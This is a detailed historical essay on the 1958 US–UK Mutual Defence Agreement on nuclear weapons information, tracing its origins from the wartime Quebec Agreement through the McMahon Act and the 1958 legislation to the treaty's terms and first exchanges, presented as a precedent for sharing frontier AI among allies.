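# The 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement as a precedent for sharing frontier AI among allies

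## What is the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, and what came before it?

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA) is a treaty under which the United States and Britain exchange information about nuclear weapons, including their design, and, as amended, nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, and Viscount Hood, a British diplomat, signed it in Washington on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later. Harold Macmillan, then British prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". In November 2024 the two governments extended it indefinitely. States seldom tell even their allies how their nuclear weapons work. The United States has nuclear agreements with France and other NATO members, but none of comparable depth. The law that Congress passed in 1958 limited the exchange of weapon designs to allies that had already made substantial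 progress on their own.

People who think about joint AI projects among allies look back to 1958 because the United States then led in a technology of great military importance and had to decide which allies to share it with, and how much to share. American companies now build many of the most capable AI systems, so Washington faces a similar choice.

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction; the United States used two of them against Japan in 1945. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off nuclear fusion, the joining of light atoms, and the explosion can be far larger. Both need fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Making it takes large plants and a supply of uranium ore, which is why governments bargained so hard over ore in the 1940s. American law treats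 nuclear weapon information as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without an official having to classify it.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) can run the model without its developer. Hosted access is weaker because the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can end access at any time.

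### The wartime partnership

Britain had been America's nuclear partner during the Second World War but lost that status within about a year of the war's end.

In 1941 British work on the atomic bomb, codenamed Tube Alloys, had an urgency and coherence that American research lacked. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm. Andrew Brown, in a chapter for Harvard's Belfer Center, attributes this to their belief that they were ahead in the science and to an imperial outlook that blinded them to the economics. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, and Britain now wanted to join.

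Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", which on paper gave the British prime minister a veto over the use of American bombs. Neither would pass information to anyone else unless both agreed.

The other clauses were less generous. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later summarised them for his colleagues in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Churchill disclaimed any post-war industrial or commercial benefit beyond what the American president considered fair. Members of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body that oversaw the work, and their immediate technical advisers could see all information. Scientists were to have "full and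 effective interchange" with colleagues on the same part of the project. Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants, which a country that wanted its own bomb after the war would need most, was to be shared only through case-by-case arrangements that the committee had to approve.

The consent rule was used once, and it was never tested by a British refusal. On 4 July 1945, at the Pentagon, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. His statement is in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945).

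Churchill had also tried to secure collaboration after the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park in New York, he and Roosevelt initialled a short note, or aide-mémoire. It said that collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April. When Wilson brought up the note in the Combined Policy Committee in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* enclosed a photostat that a special section of the Air Ministry had made and "a trusted officer" had flown out. Roosevelt's own copy survived among his papers at Hyde Park, but the officials who would have had to honour the note had no authenticated text.

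### Congress ends the exchange

Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill in July 1945, went to Washington that November to arrange for the partnership to continue in peacetime. He, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They left it to the Combined Policy Committee to work out what this meant, but the committee was unable to do so.

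One American objection, according to Arneson, was that the three governments might have to register a new agreement with the United Nations under Article 102 of its Charter, and so publish it, while the UN was discussing international control of the bomb. The Americans also doubted that they should help Britain build the large plutonium-producing reactors it had announced, because the country was so exposed to attack in a future war.

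Attlee appealed to Truman directly. He argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects at home during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, but far less readily where Britain stood to gain. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" covered basic science only. He said that nobody had told him it meant help with plants, and that he had not signed on that understanding. The memorandum both leaders had signed has no such limit in the passage that Arneson quotes, but the wartime text had used almost the same phrase for scientific research and had kept plants separate, so the wording could support either man's reading.

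Congress then settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon. Anyone who passed Restricted Data to a foreign country could face the death penalty, and the Act made no exception for Britain. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, news broke of the first spy case, that of the British physicist Alan Nunn May, which helped the advocates of strict secrecy.

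Most of the legislators probably did not know they were breaking a promise. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947. Secrecy had protected the wartime agreement from the enemy and the press, but it also left the agreement with hardly any defenders in Congress, the one body that could undo it.

Attlee's government restarted a British bomb programme, under the codename High Explosive Research.

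### Uranium and the right of consent

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946, and while American bomb production ran short of it, ore piled up in Lancashire. By the end of 1947 the British stockpile was about 3,250 tons, most of it from the Belgian Congo.

By then leading senators also knew about the consent clause. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a November 1947 meeting with Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, both members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that controlled nuclear law. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, explained that the clause came partly from a British fear of reprisals if America used the bomb in a European war. He proposed to scrap it and to ship most of the British ore across the Atlantic.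 Vandenberg wondered whether the ore could count as a return for Marshall Plan aid. He approved of Lovett's plan, but added that if it failed he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to England.

The State Department did not want to trade European aid for uranium and planned to argue from national security instead. But Britain was negotiating with a country whose money it needed, and a senator with influence over that money had privately linked the aid to uranium.

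The talks ended on 7 January 1948 in an arrangement called the Modus Vivendi. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, prepared for the Joint Committee, Lovett (1948) reported that the British negotiators had arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. Midway through the talks they went home to consult and came back ready to agree. The United States got the Congo's whole output of ore for two years and 250 tons already on their way to Britain. The British agreed to run their stockpile down to a small fraction of its size. All the wartime agreements lapsed except the parts on ore and joint administration, so Britain lost its right of consent.

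In return Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, so far as each country's laws allowed, which for the United States meant the McMahon Act. "We stand to learn more than we give," Lovett assured the committee. He had good reason to make the deal sound favourable to sceptics, but Arneson, writing some years later for colleagues, agreed that the United States "consistently" got most of the ore and shared less than the British wanted.

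The form of the deal was also deliberate. It was a minute of a committee meeting, and Lovett's lawyers had told him that such an arrangement did not need the Senate's approval. He took some pride that it was "not a treaty". He also stressed that, unlike the wartime agreements, it was made with the knowledge of the Joint Committee's members, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House. American officials had learned to involve Congress early. This made the new terms more durable than the old ones, but less favourable to Britain.

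### The offer of 1949

The Americans would have preferred that Britain not build a bomb at all. According to British archival records reported decades later by The Independent, General Sir William Morgan told the British Chiefs of Staff in February 1949 that General Eisenhower had "quite clearly proposed" to him that Britain might abandon its atomic programme in return for a number of bombs. The British refused, and it is unclear whether the cabinet ever considered the idea.

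At the end of the year, the Americans proposed a fuller version of the same trade. On 2 December Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the case to British and Canadian negotiators, and Arneson sent them the text in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*. Wilson argued that it would be more efficient for British scientists to join the American effort, which already had several years of post-war research and a large production system. There they could quickly improve a big stockpile, whereas in Britain they would spend years building facilities. He accepted that this would "curtail" the British weapons effort. The Americans would make bombs available for British use, but Britain would store only the components that war plans required. The rest would stay in the United States and Canada.

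The offer was militarily attractive because it would have supplied Britain with a bomb well before late 1952, the earliest it expected to have its own. The British turned it down because, in their view, "a first-class power" could not depend on others for such important weapons. This was partly a matter of pride, but the previous four years had also given them a practical reason to doubt any arrangement in which American officials kept the weapons and Congress could change the law.

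They made a counter-offer to limit the British programme in exchange for American bombs. TIME's *atomic age bombs for britain* described the terms. The United States would take over bomb production for at least three years, scientists of all three countries would exchange information fully, and some bombs would be stored in Britain. Press reports overstated the progress of the talks. In mid-December, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past, said the negotiators were already drafting a tentative agreement, but Arneson had just told the British that the American papers were not formal proposals.

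Any deal would also have needed the Joint Committee's approval. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows the committee's mood. At the July meeting, Hickenlooper called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive" and illegal. Senator Millikin thought the United States held "all the aces" and should play them. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had come to promise that the executive would follow a procedure acceptable to Congress.

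### Three spies

On 2 February 1950 the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the wartime bomb project in 1943 and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The proposal for a joint programme was abandoned soon afterwards.

The case also embarrassed the Americans. A note Acheson wrote to Arneson the next day (Truman Library, 1950) records that Fuchs had re-entered the United States as late as 1947 and held conferences at the Atomic Energy Commission. Wilson had accepted him because of letters Fuchs himself presented, and nobody had told the FBI. Press reports in Papers Past add that Fuchs attended a 1947 conference on which atomic information to declassify. McMahon immediately announced that his committee would take up the case.

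Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent who defected in 1951, had been closer to the diplomacy than to the science. He served on the secretariat of the Combined Policy Committee. His name appears in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) for 10 December, when the governments were bargaining over ore and the right of consent, and again in its *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) for July.

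In 1951 Herbert Morrison, the British foreign secretary, asked Acheson to seek an amendment to the McMahon Act. According to a State Department record, Acheson replied that this would be very hard. He said the administration had nearly asked Congress for a change twice, but a new spy case had intervened each time, the first being that of Fuchs. Hickenlooper and his allies had opposed sharing well before Fuchs's arrest, however, and might have blocked an amendment anyway. The spy cases gave them evidence for what they already believed and made it politically risky for Britain's friends in Washington to argue with them.

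### What a president's word was worth

Attlee tried once more to regain a say over the bomb's use. In late November 1950, during the Korean War, press reports of a Truman news conference suggested that Truman was considering using the bomb against China, and Attlee flew to Washington. Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down would not make it better.

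Truman's advisers had recommended before the talks that he make no commitment restricting American action. The next day they drafted two sentences for the joint communiqué, and from then on the official American position was what those sentences stated, "no more and no less". When they learned that the British minutes included Truman's original promise, they asked the British to delete it, saying that the president had since corrected himself. The British removed the passage from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

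Roosevelt's promises had failed because he died, and because Congress had not known of them when it wrote the law. Truman's promise lasted about a day, even though he was still in office. An American president could make a promise for his government in a private meeting, but it did not bind the next president or change a statute, and his own officials could narrow it. Britain had no court or legislature to which it could take any of these papers. In March 1951 a member of the House of Commons complained that Britain had handed over "a great national asset for the period of the war" (Hansard, 1951).

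Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The design was more advanced than the American bombs of 1946 but several years behind American designs of 1952.

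## Why did the United States agree to share weapon design with Britain alone?

Britain's first bomb changed few minds in Congress. Less than a month later, on 1 November 1952, the United States tested a true thermonuclear device, and the Joint Committee saw little to gain from an ally that had fallen behind again. Yet in June 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with Britain, under conditions that no other ally could then meet.

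### The president and the McMahon Act

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had commanded British troops in the Second World War. He thought the McMahon Act was a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was ashamed of it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, and Eisenhower later told Congress that the Act was obsolete.

The law also hindered war planning. At a conference in Bermuda that December, Eisenhower and Churchill, who was prime minister again, discussed letting British aircraft carry American bombs in wartime. British engineers could not prepare an aircraft for a bomb without knowing its size, its weight and how it fell, and the Act forbade the Americans to tell them.

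American officials wanted to loosen the rules, within limits. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II* contains a National Security Council paper on whether to "increasingly share atomic information with our allies". The paper recommended new legislation but listed subjects to withhold, including the number of American weapons and the country's total atomic capability. Allies would also not learn where the weapons were, unless a government had to know to consent to hosting them.

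Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* in August of that year. The Act opened by declaring that atomic energy is capable of use "for peaceful as well as military purposes", and much of it dealt with civilian power. It also allowed the United States to exchange outward facts about weapons with allies, such as size, weight and effects, which they needed for planning and training. The design of the nuclear parts stayed secret. The United States and Britain signed an agreement under the Act on 15 June 1955, which allowed Britain to learn how to carry and use an American bomb, but not how to build one.

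### The submarine reactor

A year later the administration tried to share more under the 1954 Act than the Joint Committee thought it allowed. The US Navy had a nuclear-powered submarine. The Royal Navy wanted one too, and American reactor technology would save the British government millions of pounds in research. In January 1956 Attorney General Herbert Brownell ruled that the administration could legally negotiate an agreement to share the information, and the two governments made one on 13 June.

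Members of the Joint Committee disputed Brownell's reading of the Act and doubted that Britain met the security standards of the 1955 agreement. Eisenhower was poorly placed to fight them because he had gone into hospital on 8 June for an emergency intestinal operation and faced an election in November. He withdrew the offer.

Eisenhower wanted to share reactor technology for ship propulsion with Britain, and his attorney general had told him the law allowed it, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy stopped him. The committee was even less likely to accept a generous reading of the law for weapon designs, so a president who wanted to share those would have to ask Congress to change the law.

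### Suez and Sputnik

Relations got much worse that autumn. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France, secretly coordinating with Israel, attacked Egypt without telling Washington. Eisenhower put financial pressure on Britain until it stopped the attack. Anthony Eden's government fell on 9 January 1957, and within two weeks Eisenhower had invited the new prime minister, Macmillan, to a conference.

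Eisenhower and Macmillan met in Bermuda in March 1957. Eisenhower raised the idea of basing American medium-range missiles in Britain, which became the Thor deployment. The missile talks had begun before Suez, but British ministers presented the plan as proof that the rift had healed. The two sides also discussed trading submarine reactor information for details of Calder Hall, Britain's new nuclear power station, though the British wanted American companies to pay royalties for any technology they used. Suez gave both governments a reason to repair relations, but it did not lead to an American promise to share weapon designs.

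Meanwhile Britain was trying to build a hydrogen bomb. Its first two attempts, in the Pacific in May and June 1957, yielded about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, well below what the designers had hoped for. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove later called the effort a bluff. John Baylis, a historian of British nuclear policy, argues instead that both devices were thermonuclear but performed poorly. Nobody disputes that in early autumn the British still had no hydrogen bomb that worked as intended.

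On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had assumed that better technology kept them safe, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead a long way. Harold Caccia, the British ambassador, saw an opportunity. At his suggestion, Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 10 October, urging that the two countries pool their resources to meet the Soviet challenge on every front, "military, economic and political".

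On the same day, a fire broke out in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England. Macmillan feared that a frank account would reflect badly on British expertise and help the opponents of cooperation in Congress. He had the spare copies of the report on the fire and the printers' type destroyed. It is impossible to know whether a frank account would have ended the talks, but he clearly thought Congress might block an agreement.

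### The promise of October 1957

Macmillan reached Washington in the last week of October and saw how shaken his hosts were. On 24 October Eisenhower told him that only about four applications of atomic energy were too secret to pool. He thought the Soviets already knew about two of them. The next day the leaders issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the law. Macmillan had wanted to call it a "Declaration of Inter-Dependence", but others found that too dramatic.

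They also set up two study groups. Sir Richard Powell, the senior official at the British Ministry of Defence, and Donald Quarles, the American deputy secretary of defense, would look at how to speed up the missile deployment. Sir Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, would look at nuclear cooperation. The choice of Strauss mattered because he had opposed sharing in 1949, and the friendship he formed with Plowden helped turn him into a supporter.

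Britain asked for the weights and dimensions of American weapons, their arming and firing sequences, their safety features and their in-flight procedures. This information would let Britain fit American weapons to its bombers and an American warhead to Blue Streak, its planned missile. That would save a lot of money and spare Britain from having to keep testing alone if the other powers agreed to stop.

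The Americans were less sure. On 25 October, the day of the declaration, officials met to decide what to tell Britain, and some thought the president too liberal about sharing. Dulles worried that a special relationship with Britain would complicate relations with other allies. Strauss doubted that the Joint Committee would approve giving away hydrogen bomb secrets. He advised drafting the amendments vaguely enough to give the president the authority he needed without provoking the committee.

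On 8 November, in a test called Grapple X, Britain finally achieved the large thermonuclear explosion it wanted. Eisenhower had made his promise two weeks earlier, though popular accounts often place the American change of heart after the test. He still had to get the promise through Congress, and the test was a real help with that.

### What the administration asked for and what Congress gave

On 3 December Eisenhower met congressional leaders and asked for more discretion to cooperate with all the NATO allies. Carl Durham, the chairman of the Joint Committee, supported him. Senator Clinton Anderson opposed the plan but had few followers at first. Eisenhower again stressed the need for mutual cooperation in his State of the Union address on 9 January 1958, and Strauss sent Durham the draft amendments on 27 January.

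Asking for authority to share with any NATO ally addressed Dulles's concern, since no ally could complain that the law itself excluded it. But it also opened the administration to the objection that the president could give weapon designs to any ally he chose, and so help create new nuclear powers, with Congress having consented in advance.

A subcommittee under Senator John Pastore held hearings from 29 to 31 January. US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) lists Rear Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the American nuclear submarine programme, first among the witnesses. The committee had fought the administration two years earlier over the transfer of his reactors, and was now considering a bill that would allow their outright sale. Quarles and Major General Herbert Loper, who handled atomic affairs at the Pentagon, had a harder time, as members pressed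 them on whether the bill would spread nuclear weapons to more countries.

Members were also suspicious of the price. Under one part of the proposed deal, the United States would have paid $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 a gram to make. They worried much less about Britain's ability to keep secrets, which had been the main issue in 1950. The Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in some fields anyway, and Britain had its own hydrogen bomb, so members saw less harm in a leak from London and less benefit in refusing to share.

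The bill that the committee and then the Senate approved was narrower than the one Strauss had sent. It allowed the exchange of weapon design information only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and only if the exchange was necessary to improve that nation's ability to design, develop or make them. An ally therefore had to need help, yet already be a nuclear power, so that the help would not turn it into one.

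In its report on the bill, the Joint Committee explained what counted as substantial progress, which the statute does not spell out. An ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, and it had to have laboratories, factories, a testing station and people trained to run them. Theoretical knowledge or a few test explosions would not be enough.

That gap caused some argument on the Senate floor. The fullest contemporary account is in the Federation of American Scientists' *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), a newsletter titled after its unrelated lead story. Senators agreed that only Britain would qualify for the moment, but some objected that without a better definition a later administration might be too loose in deciding which countries qualified. The Federation had taken a side in the dispute. Its executive committee had warned that the original bill could spread nuclear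 weapons to more and more countries, and that the more countries had them, "the more precarious becomes the stalemate". But it considered Britain a special case and thought sharing with it reasonable.

Anderson agreed with the scientists and put their statement into the *Congressional Record* on the day he introduced his own amendments. The Senate accepted the amendments, one of which applied the substantial progress test to the non-nuclear parts of weapons as well as to designs and nuclear material. Without this amendment, an ally with its own plutonium could have built a bomb by buying the other parts from the United States, an arrangement Anderson called the "do-it-yourself" atomic bomb kit.

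The bill also required any military agreement to wait before Congress for sixty days, during which the two houses could veto it by concurrent resolution, a vote that does not need the president's signature. The Federation of American Scientists reported that this provision won over a number of legislators who would otherwise have opposed the bill. The provision also applied to the smaller agreements with other NATO allies, and when the administration later submitted one with France, Congress counted the sixty days only while it was in session. For the rest of the 1958 session the wait was thirty days, so the British agreement could take effect in early August.

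The veto was less democratic than it sounds because, although the whole of Congress could block a military agreement, most members would depend on the small Joint Committee to tell them whether it had problems. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, who had directed the committee's staff, describes House members asking how they would learn of such problems and being assured that the committee would tell them. Secrecy rules had already prevented full discussion of some atomic policies, and Ramey thought the new procedure made this difficulty worse.

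The House passed its version on 19 June. Congress passed the final bill on 30 June, Eisenhower signed it on 2 July, and Dulles and Hood signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. American weapons stationed with allies stayed in American custody except in wartime. Within a year Canada and several other NATO members had their own agreements, but these covered planning, training and equipment rather than improving an ally's weapon designs.

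### Which causes were necessary?

Historians offer several explanations for the change, each with some evidence behind it: Soviet competition, Britain's own achievement, the value of British bases, the ties between Eisenhower and Macmillan, and the work of lower-level scientists and officials. The failures of 1949 and 1956 help in weighing them, because a cause already present in those years cannot have been enough on its own.

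The leaders' friendship fails that test most clearly. Eisenhower had detested the McMahon Act from the start, yet the submarine offer collapsed in 1956, while he was president. Macmillan was a better partner than Eden after Suez, and he was quick to use Sputnik. But goodwill between the leaders had existed for years without changing the law on weapon design. It was probably still necessary, because only a president could negotiate such an agreement, and one who agreed with Dulles about the other allies, or who did not care for the British, could have answered Macmillan's letter much more vaguely.

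Bases don't explain the agreement any better. American bombers had been stationed in Britain since 1948, before both failures. The Thor missiles were new, and after Sputnik the administration was under public pressure to get missiles into Europe, which must have strengthened Britain's bargaining position. But the governments had settled most of the missile terms by December 1957, months before Congress voted. If bases had been the decisive concession, Britain would have been making it before it had secured the weapon designs in return.

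The role of Soviet competition is harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks later that year still came to nothing. Its test of 1953 led only to the modest law of 1954. So a Soviet advance did not automatically make Congress willing to share much more. Sputnik differed from the earlier shocks because the public could see it and because it suggested that the Soviets were ahead in something rather than catching up. That weakened the case for secrecy, because the Joint Committee had wanted to protect an American lead, and in late 1957 many Americans were no longer sure that they had one.

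The exception took the form it did because of what Britain had achieved. In 1949 Britain had no bomb. By 1956 it had fission bombs, which were not enough to save the submarine deal, though nobody had yet asked Congress to change the law. By 1958 it had a hydrogen bomb, and opponents could no longer say that sharing would create a new thermonuclear power. The statute did not require a hydrogen bomb. It refers to "atomic weapons", and Britain's fission bombs, laboratory and factories might have met the requirement on their own. But Congress would probably not have written a requirement for Britain to meet if Britain's hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific had just failed for a third time.

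Baylis adds a less visible cause, an informal network of nuclear scientists, defence and intelligence officials, military officers and politicians in both countries who thought the McMahon Act was a mistake and worked to undo it. He calls this network an "advocacy coalition", a term from political science. The two countries had kept exchanging intelligence about Soviet atomic work after 1948, with little disruption even from the Fuchs case, so some of these people had been in regular contact for a decade. Sir William Penney, who ran the British weapons laboratory, often dined with old Manhattan Project colleagues when he visited the United States and learned a good deal about the American programme.

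There is little American evidence for this network, because disclosure was a crime and members had no reason to leave a paper trail. Baylis relies partly on interviews and private letters from British participants decades later, who may have remembered their own part as larger than it was. Much of the network already existed in 1949 and 1956, so it could not overcome the Joint Committee by itself. Baylis himself gives a large share of the credit to Eisenhower and Macmillan, and argues that the network mattered at the working level, both in reaching the agreement and in shaping what came after. The best evidence for his view is Strauss's change of mind, since he was an opponent in 1949 and later took the amendments to Congress.

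The administration also handled Congress differently in 1958, which gets less attention than it should. In 1956 it had relied on its own lawyer's reading of an existing law, and the Joint Committee felt bypassed. This time it asked Congress to change the law, brought the committee's chairman in early and accepted a veto over the result. Nobody can separate the effect of this change from the effect of Sputnik, because there are only one success and two failures to compare and so much changed at once. But the change fits what the committee had cared about since 1949, when Acheson had to promise it a procedure it could accept.

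## What does the agreement allow, and how has it worked?

The agreement that Dulles and Hood signed in July 1958 has twelve articles and takes up about eight pages in the official text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959). Most of it covers who may decide to release a secret and what the receiving country may do with it, with little about the secrets themselves.

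### Who decides what to share

Under Article I, the two countries exchange information, materials and equipment only while both belong to an international defence arrangement, in practice NATO, and make "substantial and material contributions" to it. The government sharing something must also determine that this will promote its own security without unreasonable risk, so either government can refuse a particular request without breaking the treaty. After the disappointments of the 1940s, Britain had a text that Congress had seen and chosen not to block, but Britain still depended heavily on American judgement.

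Under Article II, the two governments jointly decide what information it is necessary to share about defence plans, training, assessments of what enemies could do with nuclear weapons, the aircraft and missiles that carry such weapons, and military reactors. For weapon designs, paragraph B instead requires the government that holds a design to consult the other and then decide alone whether releasing it is "necessary to improve the recipient's atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability".

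The agreement's wording closely follows the law that Congress had just passed. Before Britain could see a design, American officials had to conclude that sharing it would improve British weapons. Britain could withhold its own designs on the same basis, though it had fewer of them.

Under Article V, each country also cooperates "in accordance with its applicable laws". Congress could therefore narrow the exchange by amending the law again, without the United States having to renounce the treaty.

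### The submarine reactor

The Joint Committee had stopped the offer of submarine reactor technology in 1956, but Royal Navy officers could still study the American programme. By October 1957 Rickover thought their questions were delaying Polaris, the US Navy's planned submarine-launched missile. He feared Congress would turn to land-based missiles if Polaris came late. By December the British officers were complaining about slow answers. Rickover proposed that Westinghouse, an American company, sell the Royal Navy a complete reactor so that the British could get on with building their own submarine. The British government liked the idea.

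Under Article III, Britain could buy one complete submarine propulsion plant with spare parts, and would receive the classified information it needed to design, manufacture and operate such a plant. For ten years it could also buy replacement cores and enriched uranium. Britain would pay the US Atomic Energy Commission's domestic price for the uranium, which answered the Joint Committee's worry about hidden favours to Britain. Britain also agreed to cover any liability for damage once the plant had left the United States, even if the American design caused the damage.

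Westinghouse supplied the reactor for HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear-powered submarine, which the Royal Navy launched in 1960 and commissioned in 1963. The reactor was an S5W, the type that powered the US Navy's Skipjack-class submarines. Westinghouse also transferred the technology to Rolls-Royce, which used it to develop a reactor for the submarines that followed.

### Conditions on the recipient

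Under Article IV, the country that receives information uses it at its own risk. The country that provides it does not guarantee that a drawing is accurate or complete, so if an American specification contained a mistake, Britain was responsible for the consequences.

Under Article V, each country may use what it receives only for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless they agree on a civil use. The treaty has no procedure for deciding what counts as a mutual interest and no court to settle disputes. It also has nothing like the right of consent that Britain had held under the Quebec Agreement.

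Under Article VI, neither country may let its security standards fall below those in force when the agreement began. The country providing information can also specify which categories of people may see it, and can restrict its distribution in any other way it thinks necessary.

Under Article VII, neither country may pass the other's secrets to a third country unless the country that supplied them authorises it or has told the recipient that it has already given the third country the same information. The rule covers a lot of technology because shared knowledge spreads through a weapons programme. By 1974 the CIA judged that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology derived from American technology, and that Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission.

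The patent rules in Article IX work in a similar way. If British scientists use American secrets to invent something, Britain must give the United States the American rights to the invention and keep only a free licence for government and defence purposes. The same applies in reverse, so each country gets some rights to whatever the other invents using its information.

Some of the arrangements remain secret. British governments have declined to publish certain sections on intelligence matters, saying that would-be nuclear states could use them.

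Under Article XII, the agreement stays in force until both governments agree to end it. The exception is the information exchange in Article II, which either government could end alone on one year's notice, but only after the first ten years or at five-year intervals after that.

### Parts and materials, but no complete weapons

Article V rules out any transfer of atomic weapons. The definition of a weapon excludes any separable means of carrying it, so a missile without its warhead does not count. This mattered later, when Britain bought Polaris and Trident missiles from the United States. The 1958 text also had no provision for selling Britain weapon parts or fissile material for weapons.

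On 7 May 1959, Caccia, the British ambassador, and Christian Herter, who had replaced Dulles, signed an amendment that filled this gap. The same day, Macmillan told the House of Commons that Britain would be able to buy parts of weapons "other than the actual warheads" (Hansard, *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)*). The amendment took effect on 20 July.

The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (1959) added Article III bis, which allows the United States to supply non-nuclear parts, meaning those made specially for nuclear weapons but containing no plutonium or enriched uranium. The parts must be for improving British training and readiness. The United States may also supply nuclear material for British weapons once American officials have determined that Britain needs it to improve them, the same condition that applies to designs. Britain can also send material to the United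 States, and it later exchanged plutonium for American uranium.

Nobody can tell one country's plutonium from another's once they have been melted together, so the agreement allows a recipient to put such a mixture to any use as long as it keeps an equal amount of its own material for the original purpose.

They also tightened the rule on Britain passing American material or information to third countries. The United States could now permit a transfer only after meeting every legal requirement that would apply if it were dealing with the third country directly, so an American president could not use Britain to bypass Congress.

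Britain could now get designs, non-nuclear parts and fissile material from the United States. Together these come close to the "do-it-yourself" bomb kit that Senator Anderson had warned about. His amendment did not block these transfers, because Britain had passed the substantial progress test. But Britain could not receive a finished weapon, and still cannot. The two governments kept this ban when they rewrote much of Article V in the UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024).

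### The first meetings

The exchange began just over three weeks after the agreement took effect, when British and American weapon experts met in Washington on 27 and 28 August 1958. The American side included Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller, who directed the country's two weapon design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Penney came from the laboratory at Aldermaston with William Cook, who was in charge of the British tests.

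The Americans disclosed nine designs, ranging from artillery shells to hydrogen bombs, and the British disclosed seven. The British designs included Green Grass, a very large fission warhead that Britain was using until it had a true hydrogen bomb in service, and Pennant, a device they had exploded in the Pacific five days earlier. They also described Flagpole and Burgee, which they planned to test in September, and Halliard 3, a three-stage design in which one explosion sets off the next. The Americans were especially interested in a heavier version, Halliard 1, and Cook changed his test programme to fire that version instead.

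Macmillan was delighted. "They thought interchange of information would be all give," he wrote of the Americans in his diary, adding that Britain was in some respects as advanced as they were, or more so. He had political reasons to think so, but the Atomic Energy Commission also told the Joint Committee that some British advances would benefit the United States. The commission had its own interest in showing Congress that it was getting something in return. Still, Cook would hardly have rearranged a costly test series if the Americans were only being polite.

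A second meeting, at Sandia Laboratories from 17 to 19 September, also went well. The designers had worked apart for twelve years, and each side found that the other had solved some of its problems. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that his colleagues had gained two years of knowledge. This is one participant's estimate and nobody can check it, but Lorna Arnold, a historian of the British programme, also thought Britain gained more from the exchanges than the United States did. She didn't consider them entirely one-sided, because the British were at least equal in electronics and high explosives.

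Accounts of the agreement seem to conflict on whether the exchange covered thermonuclear weapons at the start. In one account, the United States would at first release information only on weapons similar to Britain's own, which would exclude thermonuclear ones for the immediate future. But several of the nine American designs, including the Mark 15 and the Mark 28, were thermonuclear.

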